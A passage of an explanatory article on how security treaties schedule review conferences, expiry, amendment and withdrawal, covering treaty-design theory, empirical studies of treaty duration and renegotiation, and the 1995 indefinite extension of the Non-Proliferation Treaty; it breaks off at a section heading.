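# Review conferences, sunset clauses and periodic renegotiation of security treaties

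## How a treaty schedules its own review, renewal or end

A security treaty is an agreement in which states accept limits on their weapons or military activity. Most treaties have no end date, but the conditions they were based on change as states join or leave, alliances shift and new weapons appear. Negotiators plan for such changes in the final clauses, which set out how a treaty enters into force, is amended and ends. Some treaties require all their parties (the states that have joined) to meet at set intervals in a review conference to assess how the treaty is working. Others contain a sunset clause, which ends the treaty or one of its limits on a set date unless the parties renew it.

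Governments have used end dates and scheduled reviews in treaties for about a century. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s carried end dates, and the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons provide for reviews. It is unclear whether such clauses keep a treaty current or help it collapse, and proposals for a treaty on advanced AI have renewed interest in the question. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) surveyed arms control and environmental agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Negotiators have instead relied on dates, meetings and exit rights.

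### Five kinds of clause

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 contains all five relevant kinds of clause. Its parties without nuclear weapons commit not to acquire them, and all parties commit to negotiating in good faith towards disarmament. The wording below follows *Text of the Treaty*, from the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA).

A mandatory review clause requires a meeting at a set time, whether or not anyone asks for it. Article VIII of the NPT provides that five years after entry into force, "a conference of Parties to the Treaty shall be held in Geneva".

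The next sentence of the same article makes later reviews optional. At five-year intervals after that first meeting, "a majority of the Parties to the Treaty may obtain" further conferences. Even specialists can overlook this, as when *The False Binary* (Hartwell and Spilman, 2026) states that the article mandates reviews every five years. The five-year schedule also rests on the parties' 1995 decision to strengthen the review process, as MP-IDSA's *NPT Review Conference 2026* explains. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has the opposite default. Under its *Article VIII*, reviews follow the fifth and tenth years and then recur every five years "unless otherwise decided upon", so the parties need a decision only to skip a review.

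The third kind of provision is expiry with possible extension. The wording is bluntest in commodity agreements, such as the 1986 olive oil agreement, which "shall remain in force until 31 December 1991 unless the Council decides" otherwise. Treaties differ in who can extend them and what happens if nobody acts. New START, the 2010 treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, had a ten-year term. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), both parties had to agree to any extension, which could last no more than five years. Either state could therefore let the treaty expire by doing nothing. Article X of the NPT, by contrast, required a conference after 25 years to decide whether the treaty would continue "indefinitely" or for "an additional fixed period or periods". A majority could decide for everyone, and the clause did not list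 immediate termination among the choices. In 1995, the parties chose to extend the treaty indefinitely.

An extension can also serve as a scheduled renegotiation. *Final Clauses of Multilateral Treaties* (2003), a United Nations handbook for treaty drafters, includes the Food Aid Convention of 1999 among its examples. The convention was due to run until June 2002, but its governing committee could extend it by up to two years at a time. Before each extension took effect, members could review their aid commitments, which then stayed fixed until the extension ended. The committee extended the convention in 2002 and again in 2003.

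The fourth kind, an amendment clause, governs formal changes to the text. Any NPT party can propose an amendment, and a third of the parties can force a conference to consider it. Adoption requires a majority of all parties. That majority must include every nuclear-weapon state, which the treaty defines as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, and every party on the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The same combination of states must then ratify the amendment, usually with approval from a parliament or its equivalent, and the change binds only the states that have ratified it.

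Amendments commonly bind only the parties that accept them. The United Nations handbook points out that this can create two sets of obligations under one treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by making amendments binding on every party under Article 15, but adoption requires a majority of all parties with no negative vote, and every state that voted in favour must ratify the amendment.

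Treaties often have a quicker way to change their technical annexes. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, an executive council can recommend an administrative or technical change, which is approved if no party objects within 90 days. The change takes effect 180 days after the notice of approval unless the council or conference sets another period. This may be the most useful clause for a treaty that has to keep up with changing technology, though it applies only to matters that the drafters were willing to call technical.

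The last type of clause covers withdrawal. An NPT party may leave when, in its own judgement, "extraordinary events, related to the subject matter of this Treaty" put its supreme interests in danger. It must give the other parties and the UN Security Council three months' notice describing those events. The Chemical Weapons Convention has nearly the same wording but requires 90 days' notice. NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation* describes New START's version as standard. The Mine Ban Convention of 1997, which prohibits anti-personnel landmines, requires a full explanation and six months' notice. If the departing state is at war when the six months end, it remains a party until the war is over.

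### What a review conference can and cannot change

A successful review conference produces an outcome document, which diplomats also call a final document, setting out its findings and the agreed next steps. The document does not amend the treaty. In the NPT, for example, separate paragraphs of Article VIII cover review and amendment, and only the amendment paragraph involves ratification. If delegates could rewrite obligations by adopting a report, they would bypass the national approvals through which their states accepted the treaty. The NPT does not even require a review conference to produce a document, as Hartwell and Spilman note.

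An outcome document can still have some legal effect. Under Article 31 of the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that sets out the general rules for treaties, anyone interpreting a treaty must take into account "any subsequent agreement between the parties" on its meaning or application. An outcome document that records how all the parties understand a disputed phrase may count as such an agreement. A recommendation that states do something new over the next five years is harder to classify as one.

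The political weight of outcome documents is greater, and it builds up over time. Under the agenda for the 2026 NPT conference, reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), delegates were to review the treaty "taking into account" the decisions of 1995 and the results of the 2000 and 2010 conferences. Old outcome documents thus become part of the standard for judging later conduct. States are still careful to distinguish political commitments from legal obligations. In a United Nations record of a preparatory meeting for 2026, one group of states listed the nuclear powers' "legal obligations" under the treaty separately from the "unconditional commitments" those powers had made at review conferences.

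The value of such commitments is disputed. Supporters of outcome documents argue that parties publicly recommit to the treaty's bargain by adopting them jointly. Hartwell and Spilman cite the diplomat Henrik Salander for the contrary view that agreed documents correlate little with what states do afterwards, and add that nuclear-weapon states have often reinterpreted or ignored agreed language in later years. Both views can be true. A state that breaks a political commitment does not breach the treaty, but its critics can cite the text it accepted.

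### Consensus and the rules of procedure

Most outcome documents need consensus, which means that the chair declares a text adopted if no party formally objects. A government that dislikes the text can stay silent and explain its doubts in a speech afterwards. Unanimity is stricter because every party must vote yes. Under majority voting, a text can be adopted even if some parties oppose it.

Consensus and unanimity both let one party block a decision that all the others support. According to Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, the United States blocked consensus at the 2015 NPT conference over a proposed meeting on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. The Chemical Weapons Convention's amendment rule falls between these methods and an ordinary majority, because a single vote against an amendment blocks it but an abstention does not.

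Each NPT review conference adopts its own rules of procedure, which determine how it makes decisions because the treaty's text does not. These rules often matter more than the treaty, since identical review clauses can give every party a veto or none, depending on the rules adopted.

The draft rules for 2026, in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies collection, allowed decisions without consensus. Under Rule 28, delegates had to make every effort to reach consensus. If they failed and a matter of substance came to a vote, the president had to postpone the vote for 48 hours and keep trying. After that, a text could pass with two thirds of those voting, if they also made up a majority of all states at the conference.

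In practice, NPT review conferences have been stricter than the rule requires, and every one has sought a consensus text, according to Hartwell and Spilman. The United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* reports that in May 2026 the conference president, Do Hung Viet, went through four drafts before announcing that the conference could not reach agreement. The conferences probably avoid votes because the states without nuclear weapons could easily outvote the states that have them, and the losers would then feel free to disregard the result.

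Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, have put a contentious matter to a vote. The treaty itself lets two thirds of those present and voting decide if a further 24 hours of effort fails to produce consensus. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, records that a special session in June 2018 voted down five hostile amendments, then passed a decision on the threat from chemical weapons with 82 votes in favour.

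How a question is classified can also decide its outcome, because procedural questions pass by simple majority under both the NPT draft rules and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Under the NPT draft rules, the president decides whether a question is procedural, and a majority can overrule the president. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a doubtful question counts as substantive unless two thirds vote otherwise, which protects a minority from losing a serious point because a simple majority called it procedural.

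### The Vienna Convention's rules on ending a treaty

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* supplies the rules that apply where a treaty has none of its own. Under Article 54, a treaty can end, or a party can leave, either as the treaty provides or at any time if all the parties consent after consultation. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, a party that withdraws must leave the whole treaty and cannot drop only a limit it dislikes. A treaty also stays in force when parties leave, even if fewer remain than it needed to enter into force. Negotiators can set a minimum number of parties, as they did in the Genocide Convention of 1948, which ends if departures leave fewer than sixteen.

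Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers treaties that have no provision for ending or leaving them. It presumes that no party can withdraw unless there is evidence that the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. A state relying on either exception must give at least twelve months' notice.

North Korea tested the presumption in August 1997, when it gave notice that it was leaving the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty with no exit clause. According to the United Nations handbook, the Secretary-General, who has custody of the treaty, concluded that the negotiators had left out an exit clause on purpose and that North Korea could leave only if every other party agreed. Fourteen governments submitted views, and thirteen objected to the withdrawal. Omitting an exit clause therefore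 makes a treaty harder to leave, at least on paper, but it may also make states less willing to join.

Article 62 allows a state to argue that a fundamental change of circumstances should release it from a treaty, but only under very narrow conditions. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations still to be performed. A state cannot use the argument against a treaty that establishes a boundary, or where its own breach caused the change.

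New technology is hard to use as grounds under Article 62, because the change must have been unforeseen. Reviews under the Chemical Weapons Convention must take account of "any relevant scientific and technological developments", and a state that has agreed to look out for such developments will struggle to call them unforeseen. Finke's example of a change that might qualify under an AI treaty is an outside state gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced systems than the parties have, but negotiators would surely discuss that possibility before signing, so it too would be foreseen. A state that wants to leave a security treaty will nearly always find the withdrawal clause easier to use.

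### Terms of five security treaties

Article XII of the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention requires only one review conference, although UNODA's *Biological Weapons Convention* summarises it as requiring a review every five years. The table gives the date each treaty was signed, except for the Biological Weapons Convention and the NPT, where it gives the date the treaty opened for signature.

| Treaty | Duration | Review interval | Decision rule |
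|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | 25 years at first; indefinite since the 1995 decision | One review after five years; later ones at five-year intervals if a majority asks | Not in the treaty; the 2026 draft rules put consensus first, then a two-thirds vote; consensus in practice |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Unlimited | One review after five years; later ones by the parties' own decision | Not in the treaty; consensus in practice |
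| Chemical Weapons Convention (1993) | Unlimited | After the fifth and tenth years, then every five years unless the parties decide otherwise | Consensus first; a two-thirds vote after 24 hours |
| Mine Ban Convention (1997) | Unlimited | One review after five years; later ones on request, at least five years apart | Majority vote on requests for more time to clear mines |
| New START (2010) | Ten years, plus an extension of up to five; expired in February 2026 | No review conference | Agreement of both parties |

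## Models and data on treaty duration

New START had a ten-year term, while the Chemical Weapons Convention has no end date. Rational design theory, an approach in political science, explains such differences as deliberate choices by states, which fit a treaty's procedural clauses to the problem they want it to solve. Barbara Koremenos, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, has done much of the research on treaty duration. In *The Continent of International Law*, Koremenos (2016) argues that negotiators do not simply follow a standard template, and that they would neglect procedural details if law did not affect their decisions.

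The theory borrows from the economics of contracts. Negotiating is expensive, and longer contracts mean doing it less often. But a long contract can hold both sides to terms that no longer suit them. States face the same trade-off, except that no outside authority can make them keep their word.

### Koremenos's learning model

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a formal model of two states that know how much an agreement will yield in total but not how the gains will be divided between them. They can find out only by living under the agreement. In one example, two equally powerful states invest equal amounts in a research venture with a total profit of $25 billion. Each expects $12.5 billion, but neither knows whose industry will make better use of the technology.

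Learning takes time because other things also affect the results. Suppose one of the states expected a national income of $1 trillion and got $1.05 trillion. The extra $50 billion might have come from the venture or from a good harvest, and the state cannot separate the two using one year's figures. Koremenos calls this background variation "noise". Over several years, good and bad harvests tend to cancel out, and the effect of the venture becomes clearer.

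The simplest version of the model has two periods. The states can sign one agreement for both periods, or sign one for the first and renegotiate before the second. If they renegotiate, they use what they have learnt to adjust the terms, so that each can again expect the share it originally bargained for. In the research venture, the state whose industry had gained more would take on more of the investment. The fuller version has no final period, and states choose between a permanent agreement and a fixed-term one followed by a permanent one. States that want a trial period must also decide how long it lasts.

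The model predicts that states have more reason to want a fixed term when they are less certain how the gains will be divided, and less reason when there is a lot of noise, because noise keeps them from learning much before the term ends.

These predictions depend on several assumptions, and Koremenos explains what would happen without them. States that did not mind risk would always sign permanent agreements, to avoid the burden of renegotiating. If renegotiation carried no burden, states would renegotiate whenever they received new information, and every agreement would be short. If they could write terms for every eventuality, they would never need to reopen them. If they could break agreements without consequences, they could sign permanent ones and leave when the terms became unfavorable, in effect renegotiating by breach.

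If the division of gains is unknown but fixed, one trial period is enough, because reopening the terms after states have learned the division would waste effort. Koremenos's main case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which had an initial term of 25 years.

Repeated renegotiation works better when new shocks keep changing the division of gains. Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, gives the example of the 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which used export quotas to raise and stabilise prices. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominant shares, which also determined voting power. Many African producers were expanding quickly and wanted room to grow. A fixed term made agreement possible because every state could accept the quotas for a limited time. The parties changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962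 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 one.

A series of short agreements becomes less practical as membership grows, because the terms are harder to renegotiate. Koremenos suggests that a large group may prefer to let an institution adjust the terms, as the members of the International Monetary Fund do. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty gives its executive council a more limited role, allowing it to recommend technical changes. For political shocks such as wars and banking panics, states tend to use clauses that temporarily suspend obligations without changing the terms.

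Limits on a fast-changing technology are probably more like coffee quotas than like the research venture. Each technical advance can shift the balance of gains again, so what states learn in a trial period may soon be out of date.

### A worked example

Koremenos (2005), in *Contracting around International Uncertainty*, hypothesized that states are more likely to choose a fixed term when uncertainty is high and when they are more averse to risk, and less likely when a fixed term is more burdensome. Invented numbers illustrate how these three factors interact.

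Two states each gain 5 from a treaty in its first period. In the second, a shock gives one of them 12 and the other −2, and each state has an even chance of being the winner. Under a permanent treaty, each state therefore gains 5 on average in the second period. Under a fixed-term treaty, they can renegotiate after the first period and restore the gains of 5 each, but the talks reduce each state's gain by 1, leaving a certain 4.

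A risk-neutral state, which cares only about the average, prefers the permanent treaty because 5 is more than 4. A risk-averse state would accept a lower average in return for certainty, and it prefers the fixed term if it would give up more than 1 to avoid the gamble.

Economists call the amount it would give up the risk premium. A common approximation is *rs*²/2, where *s* is the distance of each outcome from the average and *r* measures aversion to risk. With *c* as the cost of renegotiating, a state prefers the fixed term when

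*rs*²/2 > *c*

In the example, *s* is 7. If *r* is 0.05, the premium is 0.05 × 49 / 2, or about 1.23, which is just enough to justify a cost of 1. The table keeps *r* at 0.05 and varies the spread and the cost.

| Possible results in period two | Risk premium | Choice if renegotiating costs 1 | Choice if renegotiating costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 or 2 | 0.23 | Permanent | Permanent |
| 12 or −2 | 1.23 | Fixed term | Permanent |
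| 15 or −5 | 2.50 | Fixed term | Fixed term |

The premium grows with the square of the spread, so doubling the spread quadruples it. Risk aversion has a weaker effect, since doubling *r* only doubles the premium. That would still change the choice in the middle row to a fixed term when the cost is 2.

Noise weakens the case for renegotiating. Suppose the two states can identify and correct only half of the imbalance, so that new talks leave them with 8.5 and 1.5. The remaining gamble has a premium of about 0.31, so renegotiating removes only 0.92 of the original 1.23. That is less than the cost of 1, so the permanent treaty becomes the better choice.

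The example also assumes that the losing state accepts −2, but it might instead break the treaty and demand new terms. If breaking the treaty lowers its payoff by 3 and the new talks lower each side's by 1, it ends up with 1, which is better than −2. The other state gets 4. Before the shock, each state can therefore expect 2.5 on average from a permanent treaty that the loser will break, compared with 4 from a fixed term, so even a risk-neutral state would now choose the fixed term. This is essentially why Koremenos argues that an end date can make a commitment more credible, because states are less tempted to break a treaty they can soon renegotiate.

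It is harder to explain why the winner would give up its 12. In the model, it does so because the treaty has ended and both states get nothing from cooperation unless they agree on new terms. Koremenos assumes that their relative bargaining power has not changed. But if the shock also strengthens the winner's bargaining position, so that the new split is 8 and 2, renegotiation lowers the risk premium by 1, the same amount it uses up, and the fixed term has no advantage left. Arms treaties seem especially exposed to this problem, because a state that gains militarily from a treaty often gains leverage in the next round of talks too.

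### Tests on samples of treaties

Koremenos tested the 2005 hypotheses on a random sample of agreements in economics, the environment, human rights and security, and reported strong support for every hypothesis. The later Continent of International Law (COIL) dataset covers the same four areas with a random sample of 234 agreements, dated 1925 to 2004, from the United Nations Treaty Series, the UN's register of treaties.

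To test the theory, researchers need a measure of uncertainty that does not depend on the clauses they want to explain. Koremenos describes the COIL method as using one team of coders to assess the problems that states faced and another to record the terms of the agreements. Coders could rate an agreement as highly uncertain only if they argued that shocks could substantially change how the gains were divided, or that nobody could be sure how the agreement would work in practice. About 60% of the sample met that standard. Separating the teams guards against circular reasoning, but the coders still had to judge years later what negotiators had been unsure about.

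Koremenos reports that most agreements in the sample have fixed terms, including more than 80% of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones. The high share among economic agreements fits the theory, since changes in supply and demand can quickly upset the terms of a commodity agreement. The major arms control treaties with unlimited terms are therefore unusual among international agreements.

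Copelovitch and Putnam (2014), in *Design in Context*, argued that this work had left out an important factor, the partners' earlier agreements with each other. If states design treaties deliberately, they should learn from clauses that worked before. When they added this history to Koremenos's data, Copelovitch and Putnam found that partners with earlier agreements were more likely to set a time limit and less likely to include an exit clause.

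The United States and Taiwan concluded four agreements on surplus farm goods between 1957 and 1967, adjusting the products and quantities each time. Koremenos uses them as evidence that a series of fixed terms can sustain long cooperation. But by the fourth agreement, both governments had a successful arrangement to copy and good reason to expect a fifth. Uncertainty about crops and prices may explain why the first agreement was short, while habit and trust could largely explain the later ones. This possibility makes it harder to attribute a fixed term to uncertainty alone, though it does not refute the learning model, in which experience also matters.

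Fixed terms also seem to make agreements quicker to negotiate. In *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?*, Bearce, Eldredge and Jolliff (2015) used a random sample from several issue areas and found that agreements with a fixed term, and other short-term agreements, took half as long to negotiate as agreements without a fixed term. They argue that states hold out longer for a good deal when they expect to live with it for longer.

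Bearce and colleagues conclude that negotiators can use a fixed term when they want a quick deal, and leave it out when they would accept delay in return for a more durable one. This advice holds only if the fixed term itself makes negotiations faster. Negotiators may also choose fixed terms for narrow or routine subjects that they would have settled quickly anyway, and permanent terms for subjects that they would have argued over anyway. Any time saved may also be lost later, since the parties have to bargain again whenever the term runs out.

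### Which investment treaties states renegotiate

A fixed term gives states an opportunity to renegotiate, but they may not take it. The most detailed evidence on when they do comes from bilateral investment treaties, in which two countries promise to protect each other's investors. Most of these treaties let a foreign investor bring a claim against the host government before international arbitrators. Haftel and Thompson (2018), in *When do states renegotiate investment agreements?*, studied 2,043 bilateral investment treaties that entered into force between 1962 and 2007, and followed them up to 2010. They identified 177 renegotiations, of which about 60% produced a new treaty and the rest amended the old one.

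Haftel and Thompson expected governments to seek new terms after learning what the old ones meant in practice, and they treated arbitration claims as a source of that knowledge. Many of the treaties used broad language, and governments had often signed them without studying the consequences. Haftel and Thompson tested the idea with survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live. They estimated how long treaties lasted before renegotiation and which conditions shortened that time. They checked the results with two other kinds of model, partly because renegotiation was rare, occurring in only 0.6% of the yearly observations.

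Governments were more likely to renegotiate treaties after facing claims themselves. An estimated share of about 15% of treaties were renegotiated within 30 years where neither government had faced a claim, compared with about 25% where the parties had faced at least three claims in the previous three years. A rise in claims worldwide did not make renegotiation more likely, so governments apparently learnt mainly from their own disputes.

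Governments also renegotiated treaties for reasons unrelated to disputes. New members of the European Union were under pressure to bring their treaties into line with EU law, and about 28% of treaties involving one of them would be renegotiated within 30 years, compared with 16% of other treaties. Older treaties were more likely to be renegotiated, and so were treaties where a government had changed its political orientation since the treaty began. Shifts in the two countries' relative wealth had no consistent effect.

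These findings support the learning model's main idea, that experience under a treaty leads states to revise it, but they provide little evidence about fixed terms. Almost all investment treaties have an initial term, usually ten years, after which either side can leave or seek changes. Haftel and Thompson chose them partly for this uniformity, which meant they could not compare treaties with and without an end date. About a quarter of the renegotiations they found took place in a treaty's first nine years, before the usual term had run out, so states evidently do not have to wait for a deadline when both want changes.

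Thompson, Broude and Haftel (2019), in *Once Bitten, Twice Shy?*, counted more than 3,000 international investment agreements, of which states had renegotiated or ended only about 300. Claims by private investors force governments to look closely at the text of these agreements. Security treaties produce no such claims, so their parties have to rely on inspections, accusations from rivals and scheduled reviews for similar information.

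### Notice periods for withdrawal

A withdrawal clause offers some of the same insurance as a fixed term without setting an end date. Helfer (2005), in *Exiting Treaties*, observed that such clauses are common but had been largely ignored by scholars. Their terms vary widely. Members of the International Monetary Fund can leave at any time, whereas a state that leaves the Energy Charter Treaty must keep protecting existing investments for 20 years.

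Koremenos and Nau (2010), in *Exit, No Exit*, examined how much notice withdrawal clauses require. They argue that long notice periods can reduce free-riding, in which a state enjoys a treaty's benefits without sharing its burdens. The right to leave makes it safer to join, because a state can get out if other members depart or conditions change, while the notice period prevents members from leaving suddenly to exploit those that remain, which makes it safer to trust them. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) applies the argument about notice periods to environmental treaties.

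Negotiators seem to put thought into withdrawal clauses. *Exit Clauses* (Huysmans and Crombez, 2016) notes that notice periods differ from the Vienna Convention's default of twelve months in more than half of Koremenos's sample, though many negotiators would presumably settle on the default if they gave the clause little thought. *Flexibility provisions in the design of international law* (Koremenos, 2016), part of the same book as the COIL findings, reports systematic patterns in both the length of notice and how long states must wait before they can use the clause.

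The major weapons treaties don't fit this argument well. They cover some of the most dangerous forms of cheating, yet the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention require only about three months' notice of withdrawal, which gives other parties little time to build up their defences. Governments probably wanted to be able to leave quickly if their survival was at stake, and relied on the requirement to cite extraordinary events to discourage casual withdrawals.

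### Limits of the evidence

One measure of a treaty's success is how long it lasts. The legal scholar Julian Nyarko used this measure in a study of American agreements from 1982 to 2012. He compared treaties, which need the consent of two thirds of the Senate, with executive agreements, which do not. The treaties stayed in force longer, and Nyarko concluded that they signalled a more serious commitment.

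Koremenos objected that the study had ignored how long the parties meant each agreement to last. Among the 76 agreements in the COIL sample that involve the United States, executive agreements are far more likely than treaties to deal with highly uncertain subjects and to have a fixed term. An agreement that ends on schedule may have done its job, and a permanent treaty may require little of its parties. Koremenos argues that the temporary coffee agreements changed American behaviour more than the permanent convention against racial discrimination did.

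The objection is sound, but it makes the theory harder to test. If both the renewal of a fixed-term treaty and its planned expiry can count as success, researchers need another way to recognise failure. They would have to measure whether the original problem had gone away, which is much harder than checking whether a treaty is still in force. New START, for example, expired on schedule, but the nuclear rivalry it regulated had not been resolved.

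Selection effects are another difficulty. Treaty databases contain only the agreements that states concluded, while one of the theory's most important claims is that fixed terms make possible some deals that would otherwise fail. To test this claim properly, researchers would need a sample of failed negotiations, including those in which someone proposed a fixed term and the talks still collapsed. Koremenos's 2016 book has an appendix on selection problems, but no method of coding signed treaties can supply the missing data on failed negotiations.

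States also choose end dates for reasons that may affect what happens later. Partners who distrust each other may insist on a short term, and their treaty may then collapse because of the distrust. In a simple comparison, the end date would appear to be the cause. States may also reserve permanent terms for commitments that are easy to keep, which would make permanence look more effective than it is. None of the studies of treaty design described here separates these effects from the influence of the clause itself.

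The evidence is thinnest for arms control. According to Koremenos, the COIL sample includes almost all the major arms control agreements, but these are few. Its security category also contains many agreements that carried out the Mutual Security Act, a 1951 American law on foreign aid. A government receiving aid may welcome the chance to ask for more when an agreement ends, whereas two rivals whose arms limits expire may start building weapons. Statistics that combine both kinds of agreement cannot show how an end date affects rivals.

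## The Non-Proliferation Treaty's 25-year term and its permanent extension in 1995

The NPT is Koremenos's main example of a trial period and a well-documented case of states giving an arms treaty a fixed term and later making it permanent. The United States and the Soviet Union drafted most of the text and wanted the treaty to last indefinitely. Under their identical drafts of August 1967, a party could leave only by citing extraordinary events. Several countries that would have to give up the option of acquiring nuclear weapons objected.

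### Why the negotiators chose 25 years

Italy pressed hardest for a limit on the treaty's duration. *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration*, a declassified official history from the U.S. Department of State, reports that the Italian ambassador told Secretary of State Dean Rusk that a permanent commitment would imply a political disparity between non-nuclear countries and the nuclear powers. Italy wanted a renewable term of 15 years. Rusk replied that the Soviet Union would probably not accept less than 25 years. A month later, Italy's president suggested 20.

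In October 1967, Italy's delegate warned the committee negotiating the treaty in Geneva that future generations would live with very different technology, and that an "iron corset" which could not adjust to history might burst (Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Forty-First Meeting*, 1967). Italy proposed a term of X years, renewed automatically for every party that had not given six months' notice. A government could then leave at the end of a term without claiming an emergency.

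Other governments shared some of these worries. Switzerland argued that nuclear science was developing too unpredictably for an unlimited promise, and that non-nuclear states should not bind themselves if the nuclear powers failed to disarm. The Acronym Institute's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995) adds that Italy, West Germany and Sweden wanted to keep the option of developing nuclear weapons if many other countries did so. But some non-nuclear states favoured permanence. Canada supported the American position, and Egypt accepted the eventual compromise only on the understanding that it could not be used to end the treaty after 25 years.

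American diplomats in Geneva drafted two compromises. Under the first, a conference would decide by majority after 25 years whether parties could leave. Under the second, each party could decide for itself after the conference had discussed the treaty. Washington authorised its delegation to offer the second, which would have given Italy and West Germany most of what they wanted. In January 1968, the two superpowers presented the text that became Article X(2). It gave Italy and West Germany much less, because a majority would decide how long the treaty continued and no state gained a new right to leave.

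The 25-year term thus came more from bargaining than from any estimate of how long states would need to learn how the treaty worked. The United States also promoted a Japanese proposal for reviews every five years instead of a limited term, while the Soviet Union objected that regular reviews would contradict unlimited duration. In 1995, governments returned to the idea of trading regular reviews for a permanent treaty.

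### The three choices in Article X(2)

The clause gave the conference three choices: extend the treaty indefinitely, for one final fixed period, or for a series of periods. Thomas Graham, then general counsel of the American arms control agency, analyzed the consequences in *The Duration of the Nuclear NonProliferation Treaty* (1989). The conference could technically have extended the treaty by a single week, but it could not attach new conditions without amending the treaty.

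Article X(2) did not specify what would happen if the conference reached no decision. A Soviet diplomat had raised the question in 1967, and the American delegation suggested answering that the treaty would remain in force until the conference reached one. Graham came to the same conclusion from the text and the negotiating history. The question mattered because India's prime minister and Nigeria's United Nations delegation had said in 1988 that the treaty would expire in 1995.

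The third choice also needed a rule for renewal. Each new period could start automatically unless a majority voted against it, or only if a majority voted for it. If governments did nothing, the treaty would continue under the first rule and end under the second. In *South Africa and the 1995 NPT Review Conference* (2026), the South African diplomat Jean du Preez recalls recommending the second rule, with 15-year periods, to the foreign minister in February 1995.

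Any decision on extension required a majority of all 178 parties, or 90 votes, including those that stayed away. Low attendance could defeat an option that most of the states present supported. *Extending the NPT?* (Onderco and Nuti 2020), a volume based on discussions with former negotiators, reports that barely half the parties attended a preparatory meeting in September 1994, which alarmed Western diplomats.

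### The road to a decision without a vote

The United States, Russia, Britain and France campaigned to make the treaty permanent. They and their allies lobbied governments around the world, some of which complained of threats or inducements over aid and trade. The nuclear powers also made concessions. In April 1995, Britain announced that it would retire its free-fall nuclear bombs by the end of 1998, and Britain and France stopped asking for safety tests to be exempt from the planned nuclear test ban. The Security Council also updated its assurances to states without nuclear weapons. The United States had already dropped its demand for a right to leave the test ban after ten years.

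Many developing countries wanted a secret ballot to protect them from this pressure, while Western and Eastern European states wanted an open one. The dispute was unsettled when the conference opened in New York on 17 April, with 175 parties taking part.

Two days later, South Africa's foreign minister, Alfred Nzo, supported making the treaty permanent but proposed a set of principles as a "yardstick" for judging all parties, together with a stronger review process. South Africa had dismantled its own small nuclear arsenal and joined the treaty in 1991. According to du Preez, Deputy President Thabo Mbeki had chosen South Africa's position at a meeting in Pretoria on 1 and 2 April, although Nzo himself preferred a limited extension. Officials drafted the principles overnight.

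The Acronym Institute's *The Non-Proliferation Treaty* (2000) attributes South Africa's position partly to Western pressure. Du Preez found no evidence that this pressure swayed Mbeki, but acknowledged that letters from President Clinton and General Colin Powell had prompted the meeting. American lobbying probably helped put the question before Mbeki, whether or not it influenced his decision.

The conference president, Sri Lankan diplomat Jayantha Dhanapala, used the South African proposal as the basis for private talks among about 25 delegations. *Multilateral Diplomacy and the NPT* (Dhanapala and Rydell, 2005) describes a majority that favoured permanence but wanted more progress on disarmament. The Non-Aligned Movement, to which most developing countries belonged, met in Bandung, Indonesia, in late April but could not agree on an alternative.

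By the 5 May deadline, the conference had three proposals. Canada's, submitted on behalf of 103 states and later joined by eight more, was simply to extend the treaty indefinitely. Mexico's combined indefinite extension with disarmament goals. Indonesia and ten other states, later joined by three more, proposed 25-year periods that would renew automatically unless the parties voted against renewal.

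On paper, Canada had 21 more supporters than it needed, but du Preez doubts that they would all have voted for permanence. Many delegates privately admitted signing without instructions from their capitals. Two advocacy groups examined delegations' statements and counted only 63 to 73 states in favour of unconditional permanence, with about 92 undecided or preferring something else. A secret vote would have been much riskier than an open one, which would probably still have succeeded because any government that broke its word would have done so in front of the states that had lobbied it.

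Dhanapala wanted to avoid any vote because he feared that a visible split would weaken the treaty. Article X(2) required only that a majority support an option, so he asked the conference to recognise that such a majority existed. A draft of 7 May began "Decides, by consensus", but he removed those words because some states would accept that a majority existed but would not endorse indefinite extension. In the final text, the conference decided that, "as a majority exists" for indefinite extension, the treaty "shall continue in force indefinitely".

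A dispute over Israel's absence from the treaty nearly upset this plan. Egypt had told the United States in 1994 that it would not support permanence unless Israel, which was widely believed to have nuclear weapons, took a concrete step towards joining. On 9 May, fourteen Arab states introduced a resolution calling on Israel by name to join. The United States would not accept this, and a proposal to name the region's other non-members as well failed. Egypt then threatened to call a vote.

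Dhanapala took over the negotiations and secured a milder text, which called on all states in the region to join the treaty "without exception" but named none of them. The Arab states would not sponsor it, so the United States, Russia and Britain did, as the treaty's depositaries, the governments that hold its official documents.

The conference met shortly after noon on 11 May. The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the 17th Meeting* (1995) shows that Dhanapala asked for objections, heard none and declared the three decisions adopted, followed by the resolution. Several delegates then spoke against measures they had not objected to. Syria and Egypt refused to support permanence while Israel remained outside the treaty. China's delegate called the decision unanimous, but Malaysia's insisted that it lacked the conference's consensus and that a secret ballot would have gone differently.

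### What the package promised

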